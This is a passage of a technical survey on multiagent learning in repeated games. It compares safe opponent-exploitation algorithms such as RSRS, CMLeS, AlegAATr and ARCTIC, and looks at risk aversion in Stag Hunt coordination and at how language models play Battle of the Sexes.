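| Agent's role | Maximin strategy, worst case | Best commitment, ties in the agent's favour | Best commitment, ties against the agent | Commitment adjusted to avoid ties |
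|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evader | 9.25 | 10.63 | 6.63 | 10.56 |
| Pursuer | 4.25 | 7.38 | 3.38 | 7.18 |

If the opponent broke ties against the agent, the agent would do worse than if it had played safe. The evader can remove this risk by adjusting its probabilities slightly, to 0.42, 0.32, 0.225 and 0.035 for the four locations in order of value. The pursuer then strictly prefers to search the most valuable location, and the evader gives up only 0.07. Damer and Gini do not explain how their simulated opponents broke ties.

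They also claim that treating the opponent as a follower brings a significant gain in more cooperative games. They ran tests on Battle of the Sexes (the voting game described earlier), Chicken, Stag Hunt and several other games, but left out the graphs for lack of space. Damer's dissertation doesn't include the graphs either.

The claim is plausible for an opponent that best-responds. In the voting game, an agent that always votes for A would earn 2, three times its safety value. In Chicken, an agent that always drives straight would earn 1 instead of −1. But these figures are for an opponent that already knows the agent's strategy. They do not show how long RSRS takes to learn the right weight, or whether its budget allows it to commit.

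*Generalized Multiagent Learning with Performance Bound* (Banerjee and Peng, 2007) reports experiments with coordination games in which GIGA-WoLF could settle on undesirable equilibria where the paper's own algorithm reached better ones.

### Opponents with a memory

The best-responding and worst-case opponents in these experiments react only to the agent's current strategy. Many opponents also react to the agent's earlier moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in a single round, but both players do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

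In Powers and colleagues' version of the game, always cooperating with Tit-for-Tat earns 3 a round, while always defecting earns 1. A no-regret algorithm such as GIGA-WoLF ends up defecting because it compares its payoff with what other moves would have earned against the same sequence of opponent moves, without accounting for how its own moves affect that sequence.

RSRS would also defect in every round. It accounts only for how the opponent would respond within a single round, where defection is each player's best response to anything the other does. Learning a better prediction weight therefore wouldn't change how it plays.

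Powers and colleagues took a different approach. Their algorithms try to work out what kind of opponent they face, play a long-run best response if they succeed, and fall back on the maximin strategy if they don't. For two-player games, they set three requirements:

- Against an opponent from a chosen target class, the agent's average payoff must be within ε of the most it could earn against that opponent. They call this targeted optimality.
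- When the agent plays a copy of itself, the outcome must be Pareto efficient, so that neither player could gain without the other losing.
- Against any opponent, the average payoff must be within ε of the safety value.

The agent must meet the requirements with probability at least 1 − δ, but only after an initial period of exploration. Exploration can do permanent damage. Powers and colleagues describe one opponent who cooperates until the agent first defects, and another who cooperates until the agent first cooperates. Both then defect forever. The agent can't tell them apart before it moves, so it can't do as well as possible against both.

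PCM(A) ("Partition, Coordinate and Monitor") targets opponents whose next move depends only on the last k rounds. It counts the opponent's moves after each possible sequence of k rounds and calculates the best long-run response. If the frequencies change over time, it classifies the opponent as outside the target class. TPCM(A), a version for two players, first tries to teach the opponent to play towards an outcome that suits the agent and gives the opponent more than its safety value, punishing any departure. If the agent's average payoff falls below its safety value, the algorithm switches to the maximin strategy.

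Powers and colleagues tested their algorithms on a large collection of games, in matches of 200,000 rounds, and measured payoffs over the last 20,000. TPCM(A), with k set to 1, did better than the other algorithms in nearly every two-player game. In four-player games, a simpler version that targets only opponents with a fixed mixed strategy averaged 0.272 a round, compared with 0.230 for GIGA-WoLF, on a scale from −1 to 1. In matches of 5,000 rounds, still fifty times as long as Damer and Gini's, the averages were 0.259 and 0.223.

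Powers and colleagues' safety guarantee is slow to take effect. For the simpler version, with payoffs between 0 and 1, they allow the agent to lose up to one point a round during τ rounds of exploration. They then add 2τ/ε rounds to reduce the average loss. If exploration takes 1,000 rounds and ε is 0.01, this adds 200,000 rounds. On the same payoff scale, Safe Policy Selection brings its average shortfall below 0.01 in a little over 700 rounds, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best response. Powers and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by giving the agent a different default behaviour for each game and using McCracken and Bowling's method to secure the safety value.

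A safety guarantee can be exploited when players' interests only partly conflict. If a driver in Chicken knows that the other driver must secure its safety value, the best plan is to drive straight every time and wait for the other to start swerving. Two safe algorithms therefore can't be best responses to each other in that game.

### Finding out how much the opponent remembers

PCM(A) has to observe every possible sequence of k rounds often enough to learn the opponent's response, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with k. If the agent sets k high to cover more opponents, it can explore for a very long time even when its actual opponent has a short memory.

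Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, addressed this with an algorithm called CMLeS. The agent needs only an upper limit on the opponent's memory. It keeps a separate model for each memory length from zero to just above the limit, and compares each model with the next longer one. If the opponent really remembers five rounds, a model based on six should make the same predictions as a model based on five, apart from sampling noise. CMLeS chooses the shortest memory beyond which the differences between successive models stay below

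√( (2/v) · ln(4/ρ) ),

where v is the number of times the agent has seen the longer of the two sequences it is comparing and ρ is a small permitted probability of error. With ρ at 0.01, the threshold is 0.35 after 100 observations and 0.11 after 1,000. Once it has chosen a memory length, the agent learns the best long-run response to an opponent of that kind. If no length passes the test, it plays the maximin strategy.

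Against an opponent within the memory limit, CMLeS gets close to the best possible payoff with high probability. When it plays copies of itself, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. Against any other opponent, it converges to the maximin strategy, unless the opponent knows exactly how CMLeS makes its decisions and can plan to fool it. This exception matters a great deal here because this kind of opponent beats fictitious play. The bound for Safe Policy Selection has no such exception.

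Chakraborty and Stone tested CMLeS in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma with a memory limit of ten rounds. The two opponents cooperated unless CMLeS had defected in the last five rounds. CMLeS identified the correct memory length in about 2,000 rounds and was playing almost perfectly by round 16,000. When the opponents played at random half the time, it needed about 30,000 rounds.

PCM(A) did much worse in both tests because it was still exploring. Chakraborty and Stone had included an opponent with a ten-round memory in its target class, so it had to explore sequences of ten rounds. Three players with two moves each can produce more than a billion of these, but only 32,768 sequences of five rounds. The comparison is fair if the agent is given only an upper limit on the opponent's memory, but PCM(A) would have had a much easier task if it had been given the true length. Chakraborty and Stone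 left out their experiments on safety for lack of space.

Some of this cost is unavoidable. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) proves that an opponent who remembers m rounds can force any learner into regret of order

(1/m) · √(A^(m−1) · B^(m−1) · T)

over T rounds, where A and B are the numbers of moves available to the agent and the opponent. The result holds even when the agent knows m. With three moves each, every additional round of memory roughly triples the regret, apart from the factor 1/m. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) also treats the last few rounds as the state of the game, and one of its methods requires the opponent to change strategy slowly.

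### Tracking the assumptions behind a strategy

A match of 20 or 50 rounds is too short for algorithms that need thousands of rounds to explore. In *AlegAATr the Bandit*, Pedersen and Crandall (2023) give the agent six ready-made behaviours and have it check the assumptions behind each one. One behaviour is the maximin strategy, which assumes that the opponent wants to minimise the agent's payoff. Another is an equilibrium strategy, which assumes that the opponent best-responds in each round. The other four cooperate or try to bully the opponent, with or without punishment, or let the opponent have its way.

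Before each round, the agent scores from 0 to 1 how well each assumption fits the match so far. It has learned from training matches how much each behaviour's payoff changes when its assumptions fail. It multiplies the payoff each behaviour ought to earn by this correction and chooses the behaviour with the highest result.

In one 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent defected until round 11, then began to cooperate and punish defection. AlegAATr immediately raised its forecasts for cooperation and began to cooperate. It reacted much faster than RSRS did in the five-move game, but AlegAATr had trained against opponents who changed their behaviour, whereas RSRS had no training.

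Pedersen and Crandall compared AlegAATr with three other algorithms in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Block Dilemma. One of the three, S++, had come first in an earlier comparison of 25 algorithms. Over matches of 20 rounds, AlegAATr earned significantly more than all three. A simpler version of AlegAATr also did well in 50-round matches across five games. When each algorithm played a copy of itself, AlegAATr's normalised payoff was 0.14 to 0.28 higher than its rivals'. Against opponents that kept to one of the ready-made behaviours, it led two of the rivals by 0.17 and 0.20 but the third by only 0.02. When the opponents were the three other learning algorithms, it led by only 0.02 to 0.03. In a study with 33 people, it did significantly better than only one of its three rivals.

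The AlegAATr paper proves no lower bound on what the algorithm earns. Maximin is one of AlegAATr's options, but the algorithm chooses it only when it predicts that maximin will earn the most, so an opponent unlike those in training could mislead it for a long time. McCracken and Bowling's method could limit the losses, since it works with any program that recommends a move.

### Recent comparisons in poker

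Recent comparisons of safe methods mostly concern poker. Guo gave several methods the same 100,000 hands of data and the same limit on their worst-case loss, 0.5 chips a hand. The methods included a best response within that limit, Restricted Nash Response and Data Biased Response. When the opponent played an equilibrium strategy, which left nothing to exploit, these methods lost value because they treated noise in the data as a weakness. Data Biased Response almost avoided this problem because it relied less on its model in situations with little data. Guo's own method, which relied on the public betting, neither gained nor lost value. Methods with the same worst-case limit can therefore perform very differently when the model is poor.

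More data may not correct the model of the opponent. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing methods do not guarantee that the model approaches the opponent's true strategy, even if that strategy never changes. It proposes an algorithm that guarantees this if the observations are informative enough. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) takes the model as given and studies how to respond safely in games too large to solve completely.

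Guo did not include RSRS or GIGA-WoLF, and neither did Li and Huang in their comparison in Leduc hold'em, which appeared a few weeks earlier. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so it would be a poor test of what RSRS adds.

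## Why caution can fail in coordination games

An agent can lose payoff by trusting a wrong prediction or by playing safe and ignoring a correct one. The methods described so far mostly limit the first kind of loss. In coordination games, the second kind can be as large or larger, and it grows when the opponent is also cautious.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the agent predicts a single move. It can trust the prediction and play the best response, or ignore it and play its maximin strategy. The loss from trusting a wrong prediction is the safety value minus the lowest payoff the best response can earn. The loss from ignoring a right prediction is the best response's payoff against the predicted move minus the maximin strategy's payoff against that move.

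In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an agent can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by playing each move with equal probability. An agent that trusts a prediction of Rock plays Paper instead. If the opponent plays Scissors, Paper earns −1, so the agent does worse by 1 than if it had ignored the prediction. If the opponent does play Rock, Paper earns 1, so an agent that ignored the prediction misses out on a gain of 1.

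The Stag Hunt is a coordination game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose each gets 1 if both hunt stag and 1/4 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3/4. The maximin strategy is to hunt hare, which guarantees at least 1/4. Now suppose an agent predicts that its opponent will hunt stag. If the agent hunts stag and the prediction is wrong, it gets 0, which is 1/4 less than it would have got by hunting hare. If it hunts hare and the prediction is right, it gets 3/4, which is 1/4 less than it would have got by hunting stag.

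Battle of the Sexes is the voting game from the first section, in which the agent gets 2 for agreeing on A, 1 for agreeing on B and 0 for disagreeing. Its maximin strategy averages 2/3 against either vote. An agent that trusts a wrong prediction gets 0, which is 2/3 below its safety value. An agent that plays the maximin strategy when the prediction is right loses an average of 2 − 2/3 = 4/3 if the opponent votes for A, and 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 if the opponent votes for B, compared with trusting the prediction.

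| Game | Predicted move | Cost of trusting a wrong prediction | Cost of ignoring a right prediction | Confidence needed to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | Rock | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Stag Hunt | Stag | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Battle of the Sexes | A | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Battle of the Sexes | B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last column shows the probability of a correct prediction above which the best response earns more on average than the maximin strategy. It equals the loss from trusting a wrong prediction, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from playing maximin when the prediction is right. For Rock-Paper-Scissors, this assumes that a wrong prediction always causes the full loss, as it would against an opponent who anticipates the agent's move.

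In Battle of the Sexes, an agent that is less than two-thirds sure the opponent will vote for B shouldn't play safe either. It believes the opponent has more than a one-third chance of voting for A, so it earns more on average by voting for A itself. If its probabilities are reliable, one of the two votes is always at least as good as the maximin strategy.

A wrong prediction hurts the agent equally in Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Stag Hunt, but it affects the opponent differently. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, if the agent plays Paper, the opponent gains 2 by switching from Rock to Scissors. In the Stag Hunt, switching from stag to hare when the agent hunts stag loses the opponent 1/4, so an opponent who is sure that the agent will hunt stag does best to hunt stag too.

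### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which neither player randomises: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Hunting stag together is payoff dominant because it gives both players more. But the agent should hunt stag only if it thinks the opponent is likely enough to do the same.

Let q be the probability the agent gives to the opponent hunting stag. Stag has an expected payoff of

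1 · q + 0 · (1 − q) = q,

and hare has an expected payoff of

3/4 · q + 1/4 · (1 − q) = 1/4 + q/2.

Stag is better when q > 1/4 + q/2, or q > 1/2. This matches the threshold in the table because the agent weighs the same two losses from misusing the prediction when it chooses between stag and hare.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's concept of risk dominance compares the equilibria by how much confidence each requires. In a symmetric game with two moves, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its move is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to make either move. Hare is risk dominant when the threshold for hunting stag is above 1/2, and stag is when it is below. (A footnote in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) states this rule backwards.) With the payoffs used here, the threshold is exactly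 1/2, so neither equilibrium is risk dominant.

Whether it is better to trust the prediction or play safe can depend on the payoff for failure. If the payoff for hunting stag alone were −1 instead of 0, a player who trusted a wrong prediction would lose 5/4, and the threshold would rise to 5/6. Hunting stag together would still be the best outcome for both players, but each would need to be much surer that the other would hunt stag too.

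### How two cautious players confirm each other's caution

Peysakhovich and Lerer describe two players who both learn. Each starts with a belief about how likely the other is to hunt stag, plays a best response to that belief, and updates it after seeing what the other does. If both beliefs start above the threshold, both players hunt stag and become more confident that the other will too. If both start below it, both hunt hare and become more doubtful. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on whose belief crosses the threshold first.

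The table shows this for two players who use fictitious play in the Stag Hunt with the original payoffs. Each starts with an invented tally of the other's past moves and hunts hare when the tally has equal numbers of stag and hare.

| First player's tally (stag, hare) | Second player's tally (stag, hare) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 3, 2 | Stag, stag | Stag, stag | Stag, stag |
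| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | Hare, hare | Hare, hare | Hare, hare |
| 3, 2 | 2, 3 | Stag, hare | Hare, hare | Hare, hare |
| 5, 2 | 2, 3 | Stag, hare | Stag, hare | Stag, stag |

Moving a single invented round from one column of the tally to the other determines whether two identical players earn 1 or 1/4 a round for the rest of the match. In the last row, the first player is confident enough to hunt stag alone twice, which persuades the second to do the same.

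When both players always hunt hare, each predicts that the other will probably hunt hare, and each is right every time. Checking the predictions against the opponent's moves would only make them more confident. Hunting hare protects a player if the opponent does the same, but it also gives the opponent a reason to keep hunting hare.

The table of losses therefore understates how much an agent can lose by being cautious in a repeated game. An agent that ignores a correct prediction loses 1/4 in a round where the opponent still hunts stag. Once the opponent responds to the agent's caution, the agent gets 1/4 instead of 1, a loss of 3/4 in every round.

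In Rock-Paper-Scissors, two maximin players each average 0, the same as in equilibrium, so caution does not lower their payoffs. In Battle of the Sexes, each maximin player chooses its own favourite only a third of the time. Two such players agree in four rounds out of nine and average 2/3 each, but they could average 1.5 each by alternating between their favourites.

If the risk budget stays at 0, the agent is only allowed to play hare in the Stag Hunt, so it never cooperates. The next section describes ARCTIC, an algorithm that lets an agent earn the risk budget it needs to cooperate.

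Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest a different remedy, which is to make the agent care about the opponent's payoff. Their prosocial agent maximises

(1 − α) · own payoff + α · opponent's payoff.

If the agent hunts stag alone, its own payoff is 0 and the opponent's is 3/4, so the outcome is worth 3α/4 to the agent. If both hunt hare, the outcome is worth 1/4 to the agent. When α is above 1/3, the agent prefers stag whatever the opponent does, and an opponent who learns this will hunt stag too.

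In two-player Stag Hunts, one sufficiently prosocial player is provably enough to lead both players to hunt stag. In simulations, one prosocial learner was almost as effective as two. But in a five-player game where the least effort anyone makes determines the result, even several prosocial players sometimes made no difference. A prosocial agent also gives up its safety guarantee, because it earns 0 against an opponent who never hunts stag.

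### Learners that dislike risk

A risk-averse learner has an extra reason to avoid stag, because stag's payoff depends more on the opponent. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use a standard measure called entropic risk. It values an uncertain payoff u at

−(1/τ) · ln E[exp(−τu)],

where E is the expected value. When τ is close to 0, this is simply the expected payoff. As τ increases, bad outcomes count for more, until only the worst one matters.

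In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 1, 0, 3/4 and 1/4, a learner that uses this measure prefers stag only when q is above

1 / (1 + exp(−3τ/4)).

A risk-neutral learner hunts stag when it thinks the probability that its opponent will do so is above 0.50. This threshold rises to 0.68 when τ is 1 and 0.95 when τ is 4. An extremely risk-averse learner therefore behaves like a maximin player, except that it would still hunt stag if it were certain that its opponent would.

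Gonzales and colleagues tested learners with different levels of risk aversion in a version of the Stag Hunt played on a nine-by-nine grid. Each agent walked to a stag or a hare, picked it up and then met the other agent to collect a payoff. Each agent got 4 if both brought stags and 2 if both brought hares. If they brought different animals, the one with the stag got 0 and the one with the hare got 2. The hares were near the starting points, while the stags were in the corners.

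The most risk-averse pairs settled on hare, with a combined return of about 20 per episode. The least risk-averse settled on stag, with about 60. Two stags give only twice the payoff of two hares, so payoffs explain only part of this gap. The risk-averse pairs must also have completed about a third fewer hunts, even though the hares were closer.

These payoffs give a threshold of exactly 1/2, so hare isn't risk dominant in the underlying game, although Gonzales and colleagues call it that. The longer walk to the stags may have given hare the advantage. Gonzales and colleagues trained each kind of learner only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

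Their paper is also inconsistent about the risk parameter τ. A larger τ means more risk aversion in its definition of entropic risk, but in its description of the experiments, the learners with a small τ are the risk-averse ones. The results fit the second reading. Learners with a large τ ended up hunting stag, as did the risk-neutral learners, while those with a small τ hunted hare. If a small τ had meant near-neutrality, those learners should have hunted stag too.

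After training, Gonzales and colleagues disrupted one agent in each pair by making it repeat a fixed move at random times. The risk-averse agents kept most of their return at every level of disruption, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But the stag hunters started with a much higher return, and a pair with a return of 60 would have to lose two thirds of it to fall to 20.

In this matrix, a fragile strategy can still be the better one. Suppose the opponent hunts hare instead of stag 40% of the time. A stag hunter's average payoff then falls by 40%, from 4 to 2.4. A hare hunter loses nothing, but its payoff of 2 is still lower.

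Caution reduced returns much less in Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a small kitchen and deliver soup. Learners with different levels of risk aversion earned similar returns with the partners they had trained with. When the other agent repeated a fixed move 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse learners kept 60–80% of their return. Risk-neutral learners, less risk-averse learners and those trained to play Nash equilibria kept less than 40%.

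Risk-averse learners also earned up to two or three times as much as agents trained to play Nash equilibria when the two first played together. Both agents received the same reward for each delivery, so the difference presumably came from the smaller rewards for steps such as picking up a plate. The difference may reflect which agent did more of the work rather than how well the two coordinated.

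### Does risk aversion make cooperation more or less stable?

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk aversion makes cooperation less stable. While both players are learning, each sometimes experiments with different moves, which the other can't tell from a real change of strategy. After a few of these experiments, a player's confidence that the other will cooperate may fall below the threshold, ending the cooperation.

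In their main example, hare always pays 2, while stag pays 5 if both players choose it and −5 if only one does. A risk-neutral player hunts stag when q is above 0.7. Ganguly and colleagues model a risk-averse player as one that subtracts β times the standard deviation from each average payoff. Hare's payoff never varies, so only stag loses value, and the player hunts stag when

10q − 5 − 10β · √(q(1 − q)) > 2.

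With β at 1, the threshold rises to 0.94. The published approximation gives about 0.75 because it divides the increase by the payoff spread of 10 one time too many. It gets the direction of the change right but makes the effect much too small.

They propose being cautious about learning instead of about payoffs. The agent keeps a running estimate p of how often the opponent hunts stag. Whenever it adjusts its strategy after hunting stag itself, it multiplies the size of the adjustment by

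1 / (1 + β · p(1 − p)).

If β is 1 and the opponent hunts stag half the time, this method makes each adjustment 20% smaller, so the agent reacts less to an erratic opponent. Adjustments keep their full size when the opponent is perfectly predictable. According to the paper's theorem, the method lowers the threshold in the main example from 0.70 to about 0.68, but the paper's table of predictions lists 0.58.

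The experiments are hard to interpret because the meaning of β changes. In the theory, a positive β means risk aversion, but in the first experiment Ganguly and colleagues call the agent with β = 1 "risk-seeking" and the agent with β = −1 "risk-averse". The agent with β = 1 learned to hunt stag reliably, and the agent with β = −1 learned to hunt hare. An ordinary learner hunted stag about 63% of the time.

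In another experiment, Ganguly and colleagues varied how noisy the opponent was, and a positive β again meant risk aversion. With 40% noise, agents with β at 1 or 2 ended up hunting stag only about half the time, while the risk-neutral agent and the one with β at −1 stayed above 90%. The agents labelled risk-averse did badly in both experiments, but the label referred to opposite settings of β. The results would be consistent if β controlled the size of the adjustments in the first experiment and the penalty on variable payoffs in the second, but the paper does not explain the change. The threshold calculation is therefore better evidence for their argument than either experiment.

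In both papers, risk-averse agents hunt hare in the Stag Hunt. The papers seem to disagree about whether risk aversion makes an agent more robust because they measure different things. Gonzales and colleagues measure the share of its return an agent keeps when the other agent misbehaves after training. Ganguly and colleagues measure how often an agent still hunts stag while it learns alongside a noisy opponent. An agent that always hunts hare does very well on the first measure and gets zero on the second.

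Neither measure shows whether caution was the right choice, which depends on how often the opponent actually hunts stag. If 40% noise means that a cooperative opponent hunts hare 40% of the time, then with the payoffs of 5, 2 and −5, hunting stag earns an average of 1, less than the 2 from hunting hare. If the noise instead means that 40% of the opponent's moves are random, the opponent still hunts stag 80% of the time. Hunting stag then earns an average of 3, so the cautious agent does worse by hunting hare.

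### Seeking risk first and adapting later

Risk-seeking learners might hunt stag where risk-averse learners would not. *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu and Fang, 2023) tests this idea in a harsh version of the Stag Hunt. The payoff is 2 for hunting stag together, 1 for hunting hare whatever the opponent does, and −10 for hunting stag alone. An agent must therefore be more than 11/12 sure that its opponent will hunt stag before stag has the higher expected payoff.

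Ordinary learners rarely end up hunting stag. Liu and Fang give a formula for the chance that two learners will do so if they start with random strategies and gradually improve them. For these payoffs, the formula gives 1/144, the chance that both start above the threshold. The true chance is slightly higher, because a learner that starts out very likely to hunt stag can sometimes move a partner from just below the threshold to above it. The great majority of pairs would still end up hunting hare.

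Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policy is a method that learns the whole distribution of returns from each move, not only the average. During training, it adds a bonus that gives extra weight to the best returns, which favors hunting stag even when the average return from doing so is poor. The bonus shrinks as training goes on, so the final strategy depends on average returns again. Over five training runs in matches of ten rounds, it was the only method tested that reliably learned to hunt stag every time.

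An agent trained this way has learned to trust its opponent, which is dangerous if the next opponent is different. Liu and Fang therefore also train the agent to predict the opponent's moves. After training, the agent no longer receives rewards, but it keeps improving its predictions from the moves it sees. The predictions and the choice of move share part of the agent's neural network, so improving the predictions also changes how it plays.

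The table shows its average total payoff with and without this prediction task.

| Game | Cooperative opponent: without | Cooperative opponent: with | Defecting opponent: without | Defecting opponent: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 20 | 20 | −100 | 0.65 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 20 | 20 | −5 | −1.08 |
| Monster-Hunt | 20.62 | 21.36 | −15.03 | −12.07 |

Without the prediction task, the agent hunted stag alone in all ten rounds and lost 10 each time. With it, the agent tried stag first and switched to hare once it saw what the opponent was doing. Hunting stag alone once and then hare nine times would earn −1, close to the reported 0.65. An agent that played safe by hunting hare from the start would have earned 10, so this agent lost nearly all of that by finding out what the opponent would do. In Monster-Hunt, a grid game in which two agents must catch a monster together, the prediction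 task helped much less.

The agent adapts its strategy to the opponent but not its attitude to risk, because the strength of the bonus is set in advance and fades on a fixed schedule. Liu and Fang leave to future work a method that adjusts this strength to the opponent's behaviour. They also give no lower bound on what the agent can earn against a new opponent.

### Language models in Battle of the Sexes

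Language models can play repeated games if they receive the rules and earlier results as text. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play against one another, simple human-like strategies and people. The models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but less well in games that require coordination.

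The earlier version of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 had trouble in Battle of the Sexes with an opponent that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 coordinated better when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

In the voting game, an agent that matches an alternating opponent's votes averages 1.5 a round, while one that always votes for A averages 1. A fictitious player would soon settle on always voting for A, because its tally shows the opponent voting for each candidate about half the time. To do better, an agent has to notice the pattern and act on it. Asking GPT-4 to predict the opponent's vote first may have helped it do both.

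In tests with *FAIRGAME* (2025), a framework that uses games to look for biases in AI agents, success at Battle of the Sexes depended heavily on the model. By the end of the repeated games, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate. These results are averages over several languages and agent personalities.

Newer models behave much like one another in coordination games, but their cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. Over four generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's. An agent that had learned to predict one version of a model could therefore be badly wrong about the next, either trusting an opponent that no longer cooperates or playing safe against one that now would.

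## Earning the budget to cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that may never risk falling below its safety value has to defect in every round. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021) look for a way around this in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*. In their version of the game, each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 1. Defecting guarantees at least 1/4, which is the safety value.

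If the agent cooperates with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is

1/4 + 3q/4 − p/4.

Cooperating with probability p therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff by p/4, whatever the opponent does. With a risk budget of ε, the agent can cooperate with probability at most 4ε, and with a budget of 0 it can't cooperate at all. But the opponent's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 3/4, three times what the agent loses by cooperating. If the opponent returns the agent's cooperation, the agent gets back more than it risked and can risk the surplus in later rounds. Roman and colleagues call the budget "risk capital" and their algorithm ARCTIC.

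### Mixing trust with suspicion

ARCTIC describes the opponent with a policy-conditioned belief, a function that takes any mixed strategy the agent might use and gives the strategy the agent expects from the opponent in reply. An ordinary prediction is the special case where the reply is always the same. The worst-case opponent and the best-responding opponent in RSRS are also special cases. Roman and colleagues describe the function as a mathematical convenience, since the players move simultaneously and the agent's strategy can't influence the opponent's move in the same round.

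The algorithm combines two of these beliefs, that the opponent is worst-case and that the opponent rewards cooperation. Under the second belief, if the agent cooperates with probability at least x in this round, the opponent will always cooperate later, and otherwise it never will. This is similar to believing that the opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, except that the opponent reacts to the agent's probability of cooperating instead of the move the agent draws.

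In each round, the agent plays a best response to the mixture

(1 − ε) · worst-case belief + ε · cooperative belief,

so the risk budget ε also serves as a prediction weight. After the round, the agent updates the budget by Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule of risking only what it has won, with a cap of 1. The cap matters after a long run of cooperation. Mutual cooperation adds 1/2 to the budget in each round, so without a cap, 100 such rounds would pay for 200 rounds of cooperating with a defector. With the cap, the budget pays for four.

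Roman and colleagues proved that if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a belief is within ε of the worst-case belief, then every best response to it is ε-safe. "Within ε" means that, whatever the agent's strategy, the probabilities the two beliefs assign to any opponent move differ by at most ε. The maximin strategy earns at least V₁ under any belief, so a best response must too. Replacing the belief with the worst-case one then lowers the expected payoff by at most ε.

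The second step holds when the opponent has two moves. With more moves, several differences of ε can add up to a larger loss, but the step still holds if the mixture gives the worst-case belief a weight of 1 − ε, as ARCTIC's does.

### Several rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the agent starts with a budget of 0.1 and always cooperates with the highest probability its budget allows. Its partner defects in the first round, then cooperates with the probability the agent used in the previous round. To keep the numbers simple, the budget updates in the table use the partner's probability of cooperating instead of its actual move.

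| Round | Budget | Agent cooperates with probability | Partner cooperates with probability | Agent's expected payoff | Next budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

At first the two players are out of step, because the agent spends its whole budget in one round and the partner responds only in the next. By round 5, the budget is large enough for the agent to keep cooperating while the partner catches up. From round 6 on, both always cooperate and earn 3/4 per round.

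If the partner always defects, the agent's first round is the same. Its expected payoff is 0.15, and its budget falls to 0. It then defects for the rest of the match and earns 1/4 a round, so its total loss is 0.1 however long the match lasts.

ARCTIC itself chooses its probability differently. Under its mixed belief, cooperation is rewarded only if the probability reaches x, so in this game the agent cooperates with probability x or not at all. According to the paper's condition, it cooperates when

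x/4 ≤ (3/4) · ε · (γ + γ² + …),

where γ is a discount factor that makes later payoffs count for less. With γ at 0.9 and many rounds to go, the sum in brackets is close to 9. An agent with x = 1 would then cooperate fully on a budget of only 1/27, although a defecting opponent would cost it 1/4, almost seven times as much.

The safety theorem does not prevent this because it assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, while the discounted total over a long match can reach 10, and the possible loss grows in proportion. The problem disappears if the agent also counts the loss from cooperating at the same rate in later rounds, which is what it plans to do in the experiments. The required budget then rises to 10/27, more than enough to cover a loss of 1/4. Limiting the probability to 4ε, as in the table, is simpler.

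### Longer matches make safety cheaper

A smaller starting budget delays cooperation only slightly. If the agent in the table had started with 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would have cooperated in every round from round 9 onward instead of from round 5.

Roman and colleagues have a theorem about this delay. It assumes that defection is a safe strategy, that mutual cooperation is best for the players jointly, and that the partner cooperates only in response to the agent's cooperation. It also assumes that the agent's expected payoff in any round is at most V₁ + d · a, where a is the probability with which the agent cooperated in the previous round and d is a constant. Under these conditions, the agent's probability of cooperating can grow by a factor of at most

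Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C)) / 2, with C = d / (P − S),

per round, where P is the payoff for mutual defection and S is the payoff for cooperating with a defector. When C is 1, Φ is the golden ratio.

An agent that is ε-safe over a match of T rounds then needs about I = ln(1/ε) / ln Φ rounds, rounded up, to reach full cooperation. If V is the best possible payoff against such a partner, the agent falls short of it by at least

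(I/T) · V − d · ε · (Φ^(I+1) − 1) / (Φ − 1).

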